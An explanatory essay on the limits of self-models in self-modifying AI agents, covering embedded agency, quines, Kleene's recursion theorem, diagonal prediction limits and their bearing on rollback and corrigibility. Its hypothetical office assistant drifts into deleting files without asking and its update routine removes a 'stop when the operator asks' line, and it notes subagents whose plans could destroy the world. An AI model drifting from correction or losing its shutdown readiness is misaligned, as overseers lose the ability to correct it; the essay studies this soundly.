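# Can a self-modifying agent fully model itself? Limits of self-models and what they mean for rollback and corrigibility

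## What is a self-model, and when is it complete?

A self-model is the part of an agent's knowledge that represents the agent itself. An agent here is any system that selects actions toward an objective, such as a person, a chess program, or software that manages a server. Self-models matter most for agents that can change their own workings. Such an agent has to judge how a change will affect it, and the people in charge may later want to undo the change or make another. Both tasks depend on a description of the agent, which may be incomplete. The subject belongs to agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment research that studies in the abstract what agents are and how they reason.

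### Agents inside their environment

Much of the classical theory of rational action concerns an agent that stands outside the world it acts on. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy (its rule for choosing actions). For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game.

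An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment that it models and acts on, made of the same kind of stuff as everything else in it. For example, other programs can write to the disk that holds the agent's memory, and someone can unplug the machine it runs on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of open problems, describes three features that make it hard for such an agent to model itself.

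One difficulty is that the agent is smaller than the world. It cannot store an accurate, detailed model of everything around it, let alone a list of every way the world might be, which a standard Bayesian learner starts with and narrows down by ruling out the wrong ones. The self-model has to share that limited space. Even a very powerful learner has this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI lies outside the class of environments it considers, so its list of candidates omits any world that contains a second AIXI. An embedded agent always lives in a world that contains at least one system as complex as itself.

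The agent is also made of parts that it or someone else can modify. Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own code, parameters, memory, goals or update procedure, so even saving a note to long-term memory counts. Changeable parts make self-improvement possible, but the agent has to work out beforehand whether a change will help. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that cannot specify its goals exactly will have difficulty guaranteeing that its successor (the agent after the change, or a new one built to take over its work) pursues them. They see no deep difference between building a successor and keeping one's own goals stable, because to an embedded agent its future self is another part of the environment.

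Finally, the agent's parts can have conflicting goals. An agent may set up a subagent, a part or helper that itself selects actions toward an objective, and give it only a piece of the agent's larger goal. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent is trying to save the world and the subagent is only trying to make money, so the subagent may suggest plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. Subagents can also arise by accident, when the agent searches a space of possible solutions rich enough to include programs that do their own optimizing.

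### Declared and operative self-models

The word "self-model" can mean two things. The declared self-model is the explicit description of the agent, written by the agent or its designers, that checks, rollback and corrections rely on. It may be a list of components, a configuration file or a page of prose about how the agent behaves. The operative self-model is whatever the agent actually uses to predict the effects of its actions and changes to itself, and it may not be written down.

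*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* contains a formal case of an operative self-model. An agent considering whether to acquire more computing power needs to estimate how much better it would do with it. It cannot use its present resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones, and the environment keeps changing while it tries. The paper proposes that the agent learn a model of itself as part of its model of the environment, and use this self-model to estimate the improvement. Wyeth and Hutter describe a related design, Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its surroundings. In both designs the agent learns its self-model, so the self-model may not match an official description of the agent.

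An operative self-model can also be good in one respect and poor in another. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that separates what it knows by introspection from what it believes about the physical universe, and connects the two with a "bridging hypothesis". They are unsure that this is the right structure, but it shows how an agent could know its own reasoning well and still be wrong about which machine carries it out.

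*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a declared self-model stopped matching the agent. The agent was a language model with a written self-description and a persistent memory. The original description emphasized careful, bounded reasoning that accounted for uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that emphasized concise, decisive answers with few caveats, and let the agent store memories of interactions in which users preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory unchanged. A second language model scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to roll out a security patch based on incomplete data.

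| Condition | Strength of the decisive trait | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

About two thirds of the shift survived the restoration by Tallam's measure, (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The agent now had a description that called for caution, but it behaved mostly like the edited version.

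With five tasks and one judging model, this is a proof of concept, as Tallam says. No condition gathered the same memories under the original description, so the scores cannot show whether the edited description shaped the memories or the user preferences alone explain the result. Tallam also scored the agent's conduct without asking it to predict its own answers, so the operative self-model was not measured. Still, anyone, including the agent, who predicted the last row from the written description alone would have been wrong. To predict it correctly, the agent would have had to use its memory as well, and its operative self-model would then have differed from the declared one.

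There is some reason to expect declared self-models to fall short in this way. A written self-description is easy to read, compare and revert. Stored memories can be inspected, but their influence on later decisions cannot, and we can learn little from a network's numerical weights except by observing its behaviour. Tallam argues that the layers that matter most are the hardest to inspect. The ratings behind that claim are Tallam's judgements, not measurements, but the ordering is plausible. If it is right, the easiest self-description to write covers the parts that least affect what the agent does.

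### An agent with four parts

It helps to have an agent simple enough to follow by hand. This one has four parts:

- an instruction text $I$, in ordinary language, which includes the agent's written description of itself;
- a memory $M$, which stores notes from past work;
- a policy $\pi$, the function that turns the text, the memory and the current input into an action (in a language-model agent, the trained network);
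- an update routine $U$, which changes the other three.

At each step $t$ the agent receives an input $o_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and then updates itself:

$$a_t = \pi_t(I_t, M_t, o_t)$$

$$(I_{t+1}, M_{t+1}, \pi_{t+1}) = U(I_t, M_t, \pi_t, o_t, a_t)$$

Suppose the agent is an office assistant whose instruction text contains the rule "ask before deleting a file". Over some months, its memory fills with notes about a user who impatiently said yes every time it asked. The policy's output depends on both the rule and the notes. Every night, the update routine condenses the notes and rewrites the instruction text to match them, within a fixed length.

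Researchers divide real self-changing agents into similar parts but disagree about whether the update routine is one of them. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) groups prompt and memory together as the agent's context and treats the updating strategy as a function that maps the present system to the next one. Tallam also keeps the update operator out of the agent's state. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes it in the state, which consists of the model's parameters, its prompts and memory, its tools, and an architecture that contains the mutation operators. If the routine lies outside the agent, a self-model can omit it and still cover the whole agent. The four-part agent includes the routine, $U$, because changing it alters what the agent will later do, just as changing its memory does.

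In the basic version, $U$ does not modify itself. We can also let it rewrite its own code, but as *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) explains, self-modification is always one part of a system acting on another, and the part making the change must stay fixed at least until the change is finished.

### Three senses of "complete"

A self-model of the assistant could be complete in the sense that it records the assistant's whole state. One could then rebuild all four parts from it, including every note and every policy parameter. The obvious obstacle is size, since the self-model would have to be as "big" as the whole agent, according to *Embedded World-Models*, a web chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

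A self-model can also be called complete if it correctly predicts what the agent will do on any input, such as whether the assistant will ask before it deletes a file. A full record does not guarantee such predictions. MIRI observes that an agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its world and still be able to infer their consequences only very approximately. The same is true of self-knowledge. A copy of every parameter in the policy yields no predictions about behaviour until somebody runs or analyses it, and either takes time. Prediction doesn't require a full record either. While the memory is still nearly empty, the single line "asks before deleting" is enough to predict what the assistant will do.

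A self-model can predict well and still fail when someone acts on it. An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes fix it, and some regularities no longer hold when this happens. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella in order to make it rain. Umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but carrying one doesn't cause it. A self-model is complete in the third sense if its predictions stay correct under every intervention that matters.

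Tallam's scores illustrate the difference. The written self-description matched the agent's conduct in three of the four conditions, including one in which Tallam had rewritten the description by hand while the memory was empty. It failed to match in the fourth, when Tallam changed the description back while the memory was stocked. A self-model consisting of the description alone was therefore right under one intervention and wrong under another, and no amount of watching the agent in the first three conditions would have revealed the problem.

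The parts of an agent that a self-model must cover therefore depend on which interventions are being considered. A part is causally relevant if changing it through one of those interventions would alter the agent's behaviour, so the list of relevant parts grows with the list of interventions. If the owner will only edit the assistant's instruction text, the model needs to cover the text, the notes that conflict with it and the nightly routine that rewrites it, but perhaps not the exact wording of each note. If the owner also plans to replace the policy with a newer network, the model must cover how much the old notes would influence that network, which is irrelevant while the assistant runs undisturbed.

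Whether a self-model can be complete therefore depends on the sense of "complete". A complete record depends on how much storage the agent has and how compactly it can encode itself. Prediction takes computing time, and is even harder if the agent's behaviour depends on the prediction. For interventions, the answer depends on which ones the model must cover, and a model much smaller than the agent may be enough for a short list. If the agent is deterministic, an outside observer with an exact record, the agent's inputs and unlimited computing time could work out both its behaviour and its response to any change. The agent itself has limited computing time, and its predictions can affect its behaviour.

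### Rollback and corrigibility

Rollback means restoring an agent to an earlier state after a change. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that alter their own settings and tools. It counts a rollback as successful when the restored state is observationally equivalent to the old one, so differences such as file timestamps do not matter. In its simplest example, an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The new state contains only the 60, so to undo the change the system must have saved the 30 beforehand. It must also have recorded that the setting existed, because if the setting had been absent, the right repair would be to delete it. Information that a system saves for this purpose is called a witness, and choosing what to save requires a description of what the change will affect.

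To catch omissions in the declared description, Sah and colleagues' software compares it with the effects the software observes, and rejects the change if any observed effect is missing. But the comparison covers only the state that the designers chose to model, and in their formal set-up the agent's policy is outside that state. For example, if the office assistant's declared self-model covers only the instruction text, a rollback restores the rule about asking but leaves the notes unchanged, and that night the update routine rewrites the text to fit the notes again.

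A corrigible agent does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, and it preserves their means of carrying these out. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they apply the same requirement to any new agents it creates. Holtman (2019) uses a narrower definition, in which a corrigible agent does not resist when authorized parties try to change its utility function, the numerical measure of how good each outcome is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is also narrower. It focuses on agents that, in specified circumstances, shut down when asked and do not try to prevent such requests, and it leaves aside wider demands such as honesty toward the developers and the repair of safety measures.

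To correct an agent, an operator has to decide what to change, and that decision relies on somebody's description of the agent. The office assistant has no component labelled "utility function". If it has begun to delete files without asking, the tendency comes from the text, the notes and the policy together, so rewriting the text may change very little, even with the assistant's full cooperation. In that case the correction fails, although the assistant meets the definition of corrigibility.

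Preserving the means of correction also depends on the operative self-model. Suppose the instruction text also contains the line "stop when the operator asks", and the nightly routine deletes it to save space. The assistant loses its readiness to stop without having resisted anyone. To prevent this, it would have needed to predict that its own update routine would delete the line, and to know that its readiness to stop depended on that line.

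## Can an agent contain a full description of itself?

If an agent stores a complete record of its own state, the record takes up part of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that there isn't room: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Their reasoning is very brief. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The agent is part of its environment, so a model of the environment in every detail includes a model of the agent in every detail.
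2. A model of something in every detail must be as big as the thing itself.
3. The self-model is only one part of the agent, which also needs machinery for perceiving, deciding and acting.
4. A part is smaller than the whole, so the self-model cannot describe the agent in every detail.

The doubtful step is the claim that a detailed model must be as big as its subject. A file of a million zeros is large, but the phrase "a million zeros" describes it completely. Demski and Garrabrant put "big" in quotation marks, and whether the argument works depends on what "big" means.

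### Counting the states

The argument becomes exact if we measure size in bits and require a full record to pick out a single state. Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of state, and 200 of them hold its self-model. The self-model can take $2^{200}$ different values, while the whole agent can be in up to $2^{1000}$ states. Each value must therefore stand for many states:

$$\frac{2^{1000}}{2^{200}} = 2^{800} \text{ states per description, on average.}$$

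A cleverer code doesn't help, because a code only determines which states share a description.

A 200-bit self-model is too small even if it describes only the agent's other 800 bits and leaves its own to be read directly. Those 800 bits have $2^{800}$ possible settings, but the self-model can hold only $2^{200}$ different descriptions, so each description would have to cover an average of $2^{600}$ settings.

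The count assumes that all those states can occur. If the agent's structure allows only $2^{200}$ of them, and each gives the self-model a different value, the self-model can record the agent's full state. For example, an agent might store the same 200 bits five times to protect them against faults. Any one copy, together with the rule that the other four match it, determines all 1,000 bits, which makes it a complete self-model at a fifth of the agent's size. The rule has to be built into whatever reads the self-model, so the agent needs some fixed machinery besides its 1,000 changeable bits.

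An agent with 1,000 bits of storage could also use 500 of them to mirror the other 500. As long as the two halves match, it has a full record of itself, but it can be in only $2^{500}$ states, so it can remember only half as much as it could without the mirror. In general, the more of an agent's storage can vary freely, the less of it an internal record can cover.

This limit does not apply to a record kept outside the agent. An operator with 1,000 bits of storage elsewhere can copy the agent's whole state. But if the agent later reads that copy and acts on it, the copy affects its behaviour, and a complete description of the agent would have to include the copy.

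### The infinite regress

Some authors make the stronger claim that a system cannot fully represent itself, because the representation would have to contain a representation of itself, and so on without end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation* (2022) uses this argument against the idea that a computer could exactly simulate the universe it is in. The simulation would have to include the computer, and the simulated computer would have to run the same simulation, so the task would need unlimited resources.

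This may be a good reason to doubt that a computer could fully run such a simulation, but it does not rule out a stored description, as a 31-character program can show.

### A program that prints its own text

A quine is a program that prints its own source text without taking any input. The obvious way to write one fails because of the regress. The Python program `print('X')` prints X but is nine characters longer than X. Adding the missing characters inside the quotation marks lengthens the program by the same amount, so the output is always nine characters shorter than the program.

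The solution is to store a template once and use it in two ways. The course notes *Kleene's Recursion Theorem* give this example:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

It works in three steps:

1. The program stores the 16-character template `s=%r;print(s%%s)` under the name `s`. In a template, `%r` marks a slot for a quoted copy of some text, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign.
2. The expression `s%s` fills the slot in the template with the template itself. The slot turns into `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'`, quotation marks included, and the double percent sign later in the template turns into a single one.
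3. The program prints the result, which is `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`, exactly the program we started with.

The template has an empty slot where its own contents would go, and the program fills the slot when it runs. In the university lecture *The Recursion Theorem*, Minea (2019) gives the general recipe, in which the program contains a description of part of itself and code that prints both this description and the rest of the program.

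The quine is consistent with the count of states. Its 16-character template can determine all 31 characters only because the other 15 were written to match. If we add the comment `#x` at the end, which Python ignores, the program still prints the original 31 characters but is now 33 characters long, so it no longer describes itself. To repair it, we also have to add `#x` to the template, which makes the program 35 characters long.

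*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats this doubling as a general drawback of self-reference, since each new function has to appear both in working form and in the description. Software can avoid most of the duplication. Python can run a stored string as code, so a program can keep nearly all of its text in one string that it both runs and prints. Self-description then adds only a little text, even to a very long program.

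### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can do more with its own text than print it. Take any computation that needs the text of some program as one of its inputs. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that there is always a program that carries out this computation on its own text. In symbols, for every computable function $f$ there is a program $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e(x) = f(e, x)$$

where $\varphi_e(x)$ is the output of program $e$ on input $x$. If $f$ returns the program text it receives, $e$ is a quine. If $f$ searches the text for a command that deletes files, $e$ is a program that searches itself for one. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) sums the theorem up in one sentence: "We can always write a program in terms of its own source."

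The proof is very short. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene gave both the statement and the proof in two lines. It needs one tool, an operation $S(p, y)$ that takes a program $p$ with two inputs and fixes the first input at $y$. The result is a program that needs only the remaining input:

$$\varphi_{S(p,y)}(x) = \varphi_p(y, x)$$

Now let $d$ be a program that takes a text $t$ and an input $x$ and computes $f(S(t,t), x)$. Give $d$ its own text as the first input, and call the resulting program $e = S(d,d)$. Then

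$$\varphi_e(x) = \varphi_d(d, x) = f(S(d,d), x) = f(e, x).$$

The program $d$ corresponds to the quine's template, and $S(d,d)$ to the template filled with itself. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene in essence constructed a self-reproducing program long before anyone built a computer. Moschovakis uses the theorem to derive a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that starts on a blank tape and writes out its own description.

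A programmer can write instructions that use the finished text without knowing that text first, because the instructions refer to it only through the construction. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018), which applies Kleene's method to build a set of tiles that simulates itself, states that there is "no chicken-and-egg paradox".

Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a function that simulates a given program for a limited number of steps. The result is a program that simulates its own code. Whether an agent could predict itself this way is a separate question. The researchers stress that the theorem shows only that such a program exists and is not evidence that any particular language model works this way.

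Svozil (2016) concludes in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* that a deterministic system that can run any program can contain a complete formal description of itself. The theorem does not account for the limited memory of real computers, but the construction adds so little text that memory is rarely an obstacle.

Demski and Garrabrant use the same technique. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would lead to. The agent and its world are both short programs that refer to each other by quining. So the remark about the agent's head can hardly mean that an agent cannot contain its own code.

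### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann encountered the regress in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined a machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts that it could join together. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the machine consists of a constructor $A$, which builds whatever a coded description specifies; a copier $B$, which duplicates descriptions; and a controller $C$. It also carries a tape, $\phi(A+B+C)$, that describes these three components.

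To reproduce, the machine goes through three steps:

1. The controller has $B$ copy the tape.
2. The controller has $A$ read the tape as instructions and build a new $A+B+C$.
3. The controller attaches a copy of the tape to the new machine and releases it.

The tape describes the machine but not itself. If the constructor had to build the new tape from instructions, those instructions would have to describe the tape, and the regress would begin. The copier avoids this by duplicating the tape without interpreting it. The quine does the same with its template, which it uses once as a pattern to fill in and once as text to copy.

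The new machine inherits only what is on the tape. If someone adds a component $D$ to both the machine and the tape, all the machine's descendants will have $D$, but if they add it only to the machine, the next generation will lack it.

The tape also leaves out what the machine is doing at any moment. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes a version of the design made of cells on a grid. The constructor reads the description of a group of cells at rest, builds the group, then activates it with a starting signal. The description therefore covers the machine before it starts but doesn't record how far a running machine has got with its copying, just as the quine's template doesn't record how much text Python has already printed.

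### Shorter descriptions and partial expansion

A discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, raised two further ways to fit a self-model into an agent. In the original version of his post *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), Adam Shimi used the regress to argue that an embedded agent's model of the world cannot be exact. John Wentworth and Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments.

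Wentworth wrote that because he is part of the world, his model of the world has to contain a copy of itself. He thought this was relatively easy to do by writing the model like a quine. The model would be "lazily evaluated", meaning that a program works out each part only when a question requires it. For example, to predict what its nightly routine will do to one line of its instructions, the office assistant could expand its description of the routine and leave the rest unevaluated, including the part that describes its own self-model. Wentworth thought the interesting question was which queries such a model can answer and how fast. Shimi agreed, and said he had confused the cost of expanding a self-referential model with the problem of defining one.

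Nesov objected that the regress argument would also rule out quines, which exist. He noted that programs of very different lengths can behave identically. Suppose the agent is program $A$, and a different program $A'$ behaves the same way. The agent can then contain an exact model of its world, $W(A')$, in which $A'$ stands in for the agent. $A$ can contain this model even though $A'$ could not, since $A'$ would then be a proper part of itself. The agent does not have to know at the start that $A$ and $A'$ are equivalent. Nesov concluded that being inside the world doesn't by itself make an agent too small to hold an exact model of it.

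Shimi replied by quoting the passage about the agent's head. Nesov called it "sloppy" but granted that the words "in every detail" are useful there. He said the argument is invalid without that context.

Nesov's objection refutes the claim that a part can never describe the whole, but the number of states still limits his method. If an agent can behave in more than $2^{200}$ different ways depending on what is in its memory, 200 bits cannot distinguish them all, whichever equivalent programs we choose. If many states lead to the same behaviour, one short description can cover them all, but nobody could use it to restore the agent's exact state. Wentworth's lazy evaluation saves the work of spelling out what the model implies, but it cannot supply a fact that the agent never stored, such as the wording of a deleted note.

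### Code and memory

The office assistant's update routine is code, so its author could easily give the assistant the full text, either through Kleene's construction or in a file the assistant can read. But the notes in memory depend on what users say and do, so nobody can describe them in advance. The assistant would have to record them as they arrive, and each record takes space.

The trained network falls in between. It stays fixed between updates, like code, but it has a huge number of parameters that nobody chose individually. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model capable of complete self-modification would need an adequate description of its parameters and of the mechanisms that run them, but not a copy of every weight. It is unclear how short this description could be. In principle, the training program, its data and its random choices would determine the weights, but the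 data would usually take up more space than the weights.

A rollback needs a separate record of any note that the update routine has overwritten. One could argue that the assistant needs no such record of its current notes, because it can read them directly. In that sense, every object contains a full description of itself.

An agent can also change its state by recording it. Svozil assumes that a system cannot measure any of its properties without altering the result, and proves that such a system cannot carry out every conceivable measurement on itself. He accepts that classical physics allows the disturbance to be arbitrarily small, so the strict limit comes from quantum mechanics. Reading computer memory normally leaves its contents intact, but if the assistant saves a summary of its notes in the same memory, it adds something the summary may not mention.

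An agent can therefore contain a full description of its program if someone builds it that way, but a full record of its memory often won't fit. If the bits in that memory can vary freely, a separate record needs as many bits as the memory itself, so it fits only if the memory takes up no more than half of the agent's storage. Once the assistant's notes fill more than half of its storage, for example, it has no room for a second copy of them all unless they are repetitive enough to compress.

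## Can an agent that has its own code predict itself?

An agent that has its own code can often predict what it will do by reading or running that code. For example, the office assistant could find in its code that it condenses its notes every night, and correctly predict that it will do so tonight. But as Svozil points out, even a complete description of itself doesn't make a system omniscient. Prediction can become impossible when the agent's choice depends on what it predicts.

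### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose the assistant is about to delete a file or ask first, and a screen shows it a prediction of its choice. The assistant does the opposite of whatever it reads, so either prediction turns out false. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping the final route of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong.

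This is a simple diagonal argument, which takes a method that supposedly covers every case and uses it to build a case that the method gets wrong.

Not every agent that sees a prediction causes this problem. Let $r(p)$ be the action the assistant takes after it sees the prediction $p$. The prediction is correct if $r(p) = p$. With two possible actions, there are only four ways to respond:

| Response rule | Action if shown "ask" | Action if shown "delete" | Predictions that come true |
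|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ask | ask | "ask" |
| Always delete | delete | delete | "delete" |
| Do as predicted | ask | delete | both |
| Do the opposite | delete | ask | neither |

An assistant that ignores the screen is easy to predict. If it instead does as predicted, both predictions are self-fulfilling, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever chooses the prediction then controls the agent. But the agent chooses its pattern of responses in the first place, so it can pick one that works to its advantage.

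The prediction can also come from inside the agent. Suppose a program $P$ takes the text of any agent and a description of its situation, and predicts "ask" or "delete" within one minute. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own text, there is an agent $d$ that runs $P$ on itself and reverses the answer:

$$\varphi_d(x) = \text{the opposite of } P(d, x)$$

$P$ is therefore wrong about $d$ in every situation $x$. A better prediction program doesn't help, because we can build a new agent to defeat that one too, as long as the agent has time to run the program and then act. So no prediction method can be right about every agent that can consult it before acting.

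An outsider can still predict $d$ by running its program on a faster computer, and this causes no contradiction as long as $d$ doesn't react to the result. The agent can also find out what it will do by finishing its own computation, but by then it has made the decision.

The idea predates research on embedded agents. Svozil, in *Physical Unknowables*, names the philosopher Karl Popper as among the first to apply self-referential paradoxes to physics, in two papers from 1950. Popper discussed Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write about each part of his life than he took to live it, so his autobiography falls further behind as he writes. A computer that tried to simulate itself in full detail, faster than it runs, would have a similar problem.

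Donald MacKay argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) that a prediction about a person's future can't account for the effect of that person learning it. Wolpert objected in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that control engineers routinely handle such effects, and called some of Popper's statements on self-prediction formally meaningless. The table supports Wolpert's objection. A predictor that knows how the assistant will respond can look for a prediction that stays true after the assistant reads it, and in three of the four rows it will find one.

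### How this differs from the halting problem

The best-known diagonal argument in computer science concerns the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof supposes that some program $H$ can always decide this. We then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to predict whether that program will stop when given its own text as input. The second program then does the opposite, running forever if $H$ predicts that the program will stop, and stopping if $H$ predicts that it will run forever. When we give the second program its own text, $H$ gets the answer wrong, so $H$ cannot exist.

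The construction resembles the contrary assistant, but the halting problem has no time limit. If the assistant always decides within two minutes, anyone can find out what it chooses by running it for two minutes. The contradiction appears only if the assistant has to receive the answer before it acts.

The halting problem is solvable for a deterministic computer with a fixed amount of memory and no further input. Such a computer must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, and an outsider with enough memory and time can detect which happens. However, a contrary agent with only a few bits of memory still falsifies every prediction it is shown.

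Unlike the argument about the contrary assistant, the halting problem also limits what outsiders can predict. Svozil imagines a physical system that contains a computer with unlimited memory and time. No general method can predict whether such a computer will ever halt, even if each step follows from the last by a computable rule. A system can therefore be deterministic but unpredictable in the long run.

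### Observers inside the system they measure

An agent needs information about its present state, as well as its code, to predict itself. Svozil notes that information passes both ways between an embedded observer and what it observes, so which one we call the observer is partly a matter of convention.

In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The theorem assumes that the observer is a proper part of the system, meaning that at least two states of the whole system leave the observer in exactly the same state.

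The proof starts from the fact that whatever the observer has learned must be recorded in its own state. If two states of the system contain the same observer state, they contain the same record, so the observer cannot tell from it which one is actual. For example, if the assistant's self-model is identical in two states that differ only in an old note, the assistant cannot tell from its self-model which version of the note it has.

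Breuer's theorem resembles the count of states for a 200-bit self-model, but it also applies to systems with infinitely many states. It has little in common with the halting problem, since it does not involve computation or prediction. It does not limit an observer outside the system, who could record the difference in the note.

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion through a diagonal argument. In Aerts's model, an observer answers yes or no, and for every state in which it tests a property, another state gives the opposite answer. Aerts asks whether such an observer could reliably detect its own accuracy. Roughly, this would require a state in which the correct answer is "no, I am not accurate". But an observer that correctly gives this answer has made an accurate observation, so it should have answered yes.

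A second observer could check the first, but would have the same difficulty with itself. Aerts accepts that real observers can be right about many properties with high probability, but they cannot observe whether their own observation was perfect.

### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert developed a single mathematical description of observation, prediction and memory. It starts with the set $U$ of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set:

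- the setup $X(u)$ describes how the device is configured in history $u$, including which question it has to answer;
- the conclusion $Y(u)$ is the device's answer, either $+1$ for yes or $-1$ for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history.

Now take some fact about the universe, $\Gamma(u)$, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, it has a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" In symbols, every history with $X(u) = x$ must satisfy

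$$Y(u) = +1 \text{ if and only if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma.$$

No device can infer its own conclusion. If it could, it would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?" It would then have to answer yes exactly when its answer was no.

Wolpert also gives a physical example, in which a computer sits in a deterministic, classical universe. There is a set of states the universe could be in at noon with the computer's display reading "yes", and the laws of physics turn these into a set of possible states at one o'clock. The computer is asked whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside this second set. If the display reads "yes" at noon, the universe will be inside the set, and if it reads "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. The display would still be wrong if the computer had more time, or even if its program included the correct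 answer.

The result also applies to memory and observation, since the definition does not specify whether the conclusion comes before or after the event. Wolpert calls it an analogue of the halting theorem, but it does not depend on what ordinary computers can do. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) notes that such limits hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and for agents more powerful than any Turing machine. The limits do not require a device that can refer to itself.

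Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. He calls such devices distinguishable. If they could infer each other, we could set the first device to match the second's answer, so that $Y_1 = Y_2$, and the second to reverse the first's, so that $Y_2 = -Y_1$, but these equations can't both be true. Neither device has to fail completely, but Wolpert shows that if each has two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their accuracies is at most $1/4$, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

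Wolpert adds a third function, $Q(u)$, to represent a device's knowledge of which question it is answering. The function's value is that question. He calls a device with this function self-aware, and requires that each of its questions can occur with either answer. Such a device is intelligible to itself only if its questions include "Am I considering $q$ and answering $b$?" for every question $q$ and answer $b$.

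A self-aware device with a finite number of questions cannot ask about every fact about itself. If it has ten questions, there are twenty combinations of question and answer, and it needs a separate question about each. In general, it has $n$ questions but needs $2n$. This limit applies however accurate the device's answers are. Wolpert proves in the same way that two such devices cannot be intelligible to each other. Both proofs rely on counting questions, not on the halting problem, and the counting argument does not rule out a device with infinitely many questions.

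Wolpert's theorems allow a lot of self-prediction. A device cannot infer its own conclusion, but an agent's action need not be its conclusion. For example, the assistant might record its prediction in one place and delete files through another part of its program. If the deletion doesn't depend on the prediction, the theorems don't prevent the prediction from being correct. Wolpert also proves that for any function with at least two possible values, some device infers it.

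### The five-and-ten problem

A correct self-prediction can make it harder for the agent to choose. To compare two actions, it has to consider what would happen if it took each one. But if it already knows which one it will take, the other is impossible given what it knows.

For an agent that uses probabilities, the trouble shows up as a division by zero. The usual way to evaluate an action $a$ is to calculate the probability of an outcome $o$ given that action:

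$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this becomes $0/0$, which has no value.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a more surprising problem for an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent has the source code of both itself and its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$ dollars, and if I take the ten, I get $y$ dollars". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

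We would expect the agent to take the ten. But consider the statement "if I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing", and suppose that the agent finds a proof of it:

1. Five is more than nothing, so the agent takes the five.
2. It receives five dollars, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is also true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

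The statement is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, this is enough to make the statement provable. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call a "spurious proof", and take the five. The agent has made no logical mistake, and more thinking won't change its mind. It also never takes the ten, so it never learns what would have happened if it had.

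Several repairs help only in part. In one, the agent looks for the shortest proofs first and takes the better action according to whichever proof it finds. In this simple world, it would take the ten. But in a world that is harder to analyse, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay short, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

Making the agent uncertain about its hardware doesn't solve the problem either. In another example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then judges the right path by what would happen to a damaged agent, and that may be its only reason for going left.

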